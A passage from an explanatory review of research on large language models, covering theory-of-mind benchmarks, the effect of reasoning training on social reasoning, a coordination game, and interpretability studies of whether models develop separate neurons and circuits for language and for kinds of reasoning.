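o1-preview's perfect score on false beliefs does not show mastery, because it scored only 36% on true ones. A model that assumed every character was mistaken would score 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true ones. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini gained 37 points on false beliefs and lost 37 on true ones, so it became more likely to call a belief false without getting better at telling which beliefs were false. The full o1 model did improve with more effort, rising from 37% to 49% on true beliefs with almost no loss on false ones.

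De Haan and colleagues nevertheless conclude, mainly from their own tests, that reasoning makes models more robust. They wrote new variations on the standard tasks and gave them to R1, Grok-3-mini, GPT-5 and a Claude model whose reasoning they could switch on and off. Claude earned 71% of the available marks with reasoning and 50% without. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues think that models already had the ability and that reasoning made them use it more reliably, much as Yue and colleagues had argued for mathematics.

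Nearly every model failed two of the variations. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and while he is at school Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase, where Adu can see it when he returns. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. In the other, the container is transparent, and only GPT-5 earned any marks, half of those available. De Haan and colleagues suspect that models fail because they can't picture the scene. It seems at least as likely that they recognise a well-known test and give its usual answer, since they also fail items that require no picturing, such as those in which a character knows something because they have been told it.

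The paper had also found models poor at sarcasm and jokes, but they have clearly improved. All the models in de Haan and colleagues' tests explained every joke correctly, and R1 and GPT-5 explained every sarcastic remark. Claude and Grok-3-mini, with reasoning on, misinterpreted the remark of a father who walks into a flour-covered kitchen and says how clean everything is. Both considered sarcasm but concluded that he hadn't noticed the mess.

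#### Does reasoning training help?

Gong and colleagues reached a less favourable view of reasoning. They compared models with and without it on three tests. HiToM's questions cover nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks, up to four levels deep. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. In each cell below, the score without reasoning comes first.

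| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7% → 54.7% | 82.2% → 79.2% | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

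Reasoning helped in every comparison on ToMBench but in none on ToMATO. Gong and colleagues attribute some of the failures to overthinking. On HiToM, R1's mistakes clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. It scored 20% on HiToM questions with four levels of belief, compared with 61% for DeepSeek-V3.

The mistakes may instead come from the experiment's output limit. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. At four to five characters per token, which is typical for English, that is about 8,200 to 10,200 characters, almost exactly where the mistakes cluster. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning never gives an answer and presumably gets no credit. Other results fit this explanation. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. And o3 scored higher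 at its lowest effort setting (83.8%) than at its highest (69.3%), which would make sense if longer reasoning hit the limit more often.

Overthinking would produce the same pattern, so the cause remains an inference until someone repeats the experiment with a higher limit. The limit is a less convincing explanation for ToMATO, where R1's mistakes were much less clustered but reasoning models still scored up to six points lower. HiToM also offers some evidence of a real flaw in how models reason. When Gong and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and its reasoning became more orderly. When the options were present, models tended to look for reasons to choose one of them instead of working through the story.

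Reasoning models get most of their reinforcement learning from subjects such as mathematics and code, so perhaps training on social problems would improve their social reasoning. Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested this in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* with Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. Training on HiToM stories raised its score on that test from 44% to 83%. It did best on questions with four levels of belief (94%), which it had never trained on, and worst on questions with one level (73%). People would find the one-level questions far easier, so the model had probably learned a regularity in how the stories were generated. On OpenToM, a set of stories from another source, none of the trained versions scored above 62%, compared with 59% before training. These results come from one small model, and a larger one might learn something more general.

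#### Coordination and persuasion

Because models may have seen so many false-belief stories, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, replaced the story with a game. Two copies of a model must choose the same word from a list without communicating. One plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

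- If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "stitches", which suits a tailor and a surgeon.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, and the tailor should realise this.
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "bicycle", the one word unconnected with either job.

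Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, each in 90 games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game of the first two kinds. Where one player knew more, most of the others did so in only 20% to 30% of games, compared with the 6% that two random choices would give. The usual mistake was for the tailor to ignore what the surgeon didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models failed almost completely unless they were told to think about the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that hint.

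Gemini 3.1 Pro had advantages in this contest because it had written the scenarios and was the only full-size frontier model. The others were small or medium-sized open models and a lightweight Gemini. Rocca and colleagues also had no human players for comparison, and two people who know nothing about each other might also fail to settle on "bicycle".

Persuasion studies give a very different impression of models' social abilities. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was better than debate champions at changing people's minds and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But persuading people and tracking their beliefs are different skills. A well-chosen fact can sway thousands of listeners even if the speaker doesn't know what any of them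 believes. Inferring a good theory of mind from success at persuasion would be a mistake, much like inferring good thinking from fluent language.

The expectation that models would remain weak at social reasoning **held in part**. Models now pass the standard false-belief tasks, but many of those tested still misjudge what characters believe when the story departs from the usual pattern. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that the strongest models of late 2026 would do better.

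## Whether language and reasoning use separate parts of the models

Mahowald and colleagues thought that to master the use of language, models may need separate mechanisms for form and function, as the brain has. They called this separation architectural modularity if developers design it and emergent modularity if it forms during training, but did not predict which kind would appear. Researchers have looked for evidence of separation in the order in which models learn and in the parts of the network that each task depends on.

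### Grammar comes first

The Allen Institute for AI releases copies of its OLMo 2 models saved at many points in training, so outsiders can see when each ability appears. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested copies of the seven-billion-parameter version on grammar and on false-belief stories. Guessing would score 50% on either test. The model passed 80% on BLiMP, a grammar test that uses paired sentences, within 25 billion tokens, less than 1% of the roughly four trillion in its main training run. It needed at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance on the stories, and even at the end of the run its accuracy on the four kinds of story question averaged only 57%.

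Brain scans provide similar evidence. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) used recordings of 49 people listening to an English audiobook of *The Little Prince*. They gave the same text to ten copies of OLMo 2 saved during training and measured how well the model's internal activity predicted activity in each half of the brain. At around 10 billion training tokens, the predictions became clearly better for the left half, which dominates language in most people. At about the same point, the model began to assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones and to write well-formed text. Its scores on school mathematics, science questions and common sense rose later.

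The timing also matched in two Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and in recordings of French and Chinese listeners. OLMo 2 learned mostly from English text, and both its grammar and the left-right difference developed later for French and Chinese. In one exception to this pattern, OLMo 2 could tell correctly nested brackets from scrambled ones well before it had learned grammar. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier suggest that it may have used a simple copying mechanism or spotted impossible pairs such as "{ )", so the task may not have required much reasoning.

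Saldaña Ulloa (2026) also reports, in *Reading Without a Reader*, that Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters learn form before meaning. Models this small are weak evidence about the order of learning, because the smallest fail at most kinds of reasoning, and a model that never learns to reason will always seem to have learned grammar first. The seven-billion-parameter models are more informative because they acquire some functional skills.

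As expected, next-word prediction was enough for formal competence in English, since OLMo 2 learned its grammar before any other kind of training. The order of learning is much weaker evidence that language and reasoning use separate mechanisms. Children learn to add before they learn to multiply, but that alone doesn't show that they use different parts of the brain for each.

### How researchers match parts of a network to a task

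One method copies the brain-scanning comparison that Fedorenko's group uses. Researchers give a model sentences and nonsense words, for example, and pick out the neurons that respond more strongly to one than to the other. A neuron in a language model is a single number that the network computes as it processes text, and its value is called an activation. The researchers then ablate the chosen neurons, or switch them off, often by setting their activations to zero, to see which abilities suffer.

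Another method uses pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as 132 − 129 = 3 and 130 − 129 = 1. Researchers measure the difference in each neuron's activation between the two problems and multiply it by the neuron's influence, which is how far a small change in its activation would shift the model's preference for "3" over "1". For example, a neuron with an activation of 2.0 on the first problem, 0.5 on the second, and an influence of 0.4 scores (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that reacts to the changed digit but has no influence on the answer scores zero. A neuron that responds only to the 129 also scores zero, because its activation is the same on both problems, even if the model could not do the subtraction without it.

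Researchers can then test the high-scoring neurons by giving them the activations from the other problem instead of setting them to zero. If these neurons matter for subtraction, a model given 132 − 129 will now be more likely to answer 1. To test whether grammar also depends on them, researchers give the model "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and replace the subtraction neurons' activations with those from "The key on the table". If the model still rates "are" as more likely than "is", it probably doesn't rely on those neurons for grammar.

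Ablation shows that a part of the network is needed for a task, but not that it is enough. To show that a part is enough, researchers look for a circuit, the smallest part of a network that can reproduce its behaviour on the task. They feed misleading activations to everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still gives the right answers.

### Neurons that respond to language

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the brain-scanning method to 18 models. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonsense words, and selected the 1% of neurons whose response to the sentences most exceeded their response to the nonsense. In ten of the models, they switched these language neurons off. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so with a random 1% of its neurons switched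 off, but with its language neurons off it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

The same method worked much less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard sums with easy ones, and false-belief stories with stories about out-of-date photographs. They found specialised neurons for mathematics in only three of ten models and for false beliefs in only four.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt even the result for language. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activation tends to pick these neurons, and setting them to zero can severely impair a model whatever their function. AlKhamissi and colleagues did find such general damage, since a model without its language neurons could not do any task presented in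 words. But those neurons responded less to equations and code than to ordinary sentences, which large activations alone would not explain.

The method also failed on larger models. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tried it on 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Switching off the neurons they had picked for mathematics or false beliefs hurt performance no more than switching off random ones. On one mathematics test, switching off the least active neurons hurt performance the most. Switching off the neurons picked for mathematics hurt performance on false-belief stories more than switching off the neurons picked for false beliefs.

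### Circuits for grammar and for other tasks

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in five models with two to eight billion parameters, all trained only on next-word prediction. They chose five formal tasks, such as forming the plural of the invented noun "trult", and five functional ones, such as tracking which box holds an apple or naming the capital of France. Each circuit had to preserve at least 85% of the model's performance. The circuits contained between about 0.7% and 3% of the network's connections on average.

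Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal task and a functional one. If a model had a single language network like the brain's, the circuits for formal tasks should have overlapped much more. The overlap with formal tasks was almost as high, at 0.09, for sums written in symbols and for copying random tokens, so the small overlap between formal and functional tasks did not arise merely because the functional tasks were in English.

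The division was clearer when the researchers tested whether the circuit for one task could do another. A score of 1 means the circuit matched the full model's performance, and 0 means it did no better than the model does with entirely misleading input. Formal circuits scored a median of 0.11 on other formal tasks, and functional circuits scored 0.14 on other functional tasks. When circuits were tested on the other type of task, the medians were 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. All these scores are low, but when the researchers grouped the tasks by score, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. Overlap counts every connection equally, whereas a circuit can do another task only if it contains the connections that matter most for that task. This may be why the second test revealed a division that the first missed.

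### Four groups of neurons

The strongest evidence for separation comes from much larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues, including Fedorenko and de Varda, examined six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning (for example, whether a rubber duck floats) and social reasoning. For each task, they scored every neuron on pairs of problems like the subtraction pair above and kept the top 0.1%.

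Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks from the same domain and 3.0% between tasks from different domains. If each task has 2,000 neurons, that is about 460 shared neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share about two. Tasks from different domains therefore share many more neurons than chance would produce, though far fewer than tasks from the same domain.

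Han and colleagues then gave misleading activations to the top neurons for one task while the model did another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain of the altered neurons | Tasks | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
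| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. How far scores fall also depends on the method, because misleading activations push a model towards the wrong answer instead of only removing information. In one model, scores on other formal tasks fell by 33 points when the formal-reasoning neurons were given misleading activations, but by only 6 when they were set to zero. With both methods, scores fell mainly on tasks in the same domain as the altered neurons.

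Social problems mention people and physical ones mention objects, so the neurons might have reflected only the subject matter. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their wording, which recovered the four domains much less accurately than grouping them by shared neurons. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that got 77% of the language pairs right but under 10% in each kind of reasoning. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

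The models have brain-like divisions between broad domains, but Han and colleagues go too far in concluding that they developed the same organisation as the human brain. They assigned many tasks to brain networks by analogy, without scanning anyone doing them. They also grouped logic with arithmetic and code, although Kean and colleagues had found that syllogisms draw on different brain areas from other formal puzzles. A closer comparison would require giving the same tasks to models and to people in brain scanners.

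### Why the studies disagree

Model size probably explains part of the disagreement. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and small models may not reason well enough to have separate mechanisms for reasoning. But size can't explain all of it, because Jamaa and colleagues tested four of the six models that Han and colleagues used and found no separation. Hard and easy sums differ in many ways, so comparing them can pick out neurons that respond to a difference without affecting the answer. The paired problems differ in only one detail, and the scoring method ignores neurons that don't influence the answer.

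The choice of method also explains a contradiction about language. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a model without its language neurons could not do anything that involved words, while Han and colleagues found that altering language neurons hardly affected reasoning. Comparing sentences with nonsense picks out neurons involved in reading any sentence. Comparing "the keys" with "the key" picks out only those that help to choose between "are" and "is", since activity common to both phrases cancels out. The large study therefore shows that models use different neurons to decide the answers to different kinds of problem, but not that they could reason without the parts that process the question.

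Han and colleagues also included many similar tasks. Three of their eight language tasks tested agreement between a noun and a word like "this" or "those", and all nine arithmetic tasks were sums or simple variants. Similar tasks share neurons, which raises the average overlap within a domain. Hanna and colleagues had fewer tasks, and most were less alike.

The overlap also depends on how many neurons are selected. When Han and colleagues widened their selection from the top 0.1% to the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, a ratio of 1.4. Hanna and colleagues found medians of 0.15 and 0.11, which give almost the same ratio. The comparison is rough, because Han's team counted neurons and Hanna's counted connections, but it suggests that the two results are compatible. The neurons with the most influence on a task are fairly specialised, while the many with less influence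 serve several kinds of task.

### Whether separation explains the later gains

None of these studies of models' internal parts included a reasoning model. The six large models had been trained to follow instructions, and the five that Hanna and colleagues studied lacked even that training. Partial separation therefore forms without anyone designing it and without training in long chains of thought, so it can't by itself explain why reasoning models later did so much better.

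Separate neurons could still be necessary for reasoning. The large models had both the reasoning ability and the separate neurons, and GPT-2 small had neither. However, as Hanna and colleagues point out, a model that can't do a task may have no mechanism for it, so GPT-2 small would have looked unseparated in any case. A better test would be to train a model in a way that discourages separation and see whether it still learns to reason. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that separate neurons stop one kind of computation from interfering with another, since predicting the end of a detective novel may take logic, physics and a grasp of motives at once.

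Reasoning training might also change how a model is organised. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the answers of ordinary models and versions trained to reason, but not the parts of the network that produced those answers. Repeating Han and colleagues' analysis on a reasoning model and its base model would test this directly. If both models relied on the same neurons, that would fit Yue and colleagues' finding that training mostly makes existing ability more reliable. If new groups of neurons appeared, separation would become a more plausible explanation for the gains.

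### Separation by design

Developers already build many models from separate parts called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. They do this mainly to save computation, and the experts need not correspond to abilities such as language or logic. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, a 2026 paper led by AlKhamissi, describes a model whose experts specialise as brain networks do. According to Han and colleagues, this design preserved reasoning performance and made the model easier to interpret and steer. Because they describe performance as preserved rather than improved, the design offers little support for Mahowald and colleagues' suggestion that explicit separation may be the safest route to functional competence.

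The expectation that models may need separate mechanisms for form and function held in part. Capable models develop partly separate mechanisms during training, most clearly for language and formal reasoning, but nobody has shown that models need this separation.
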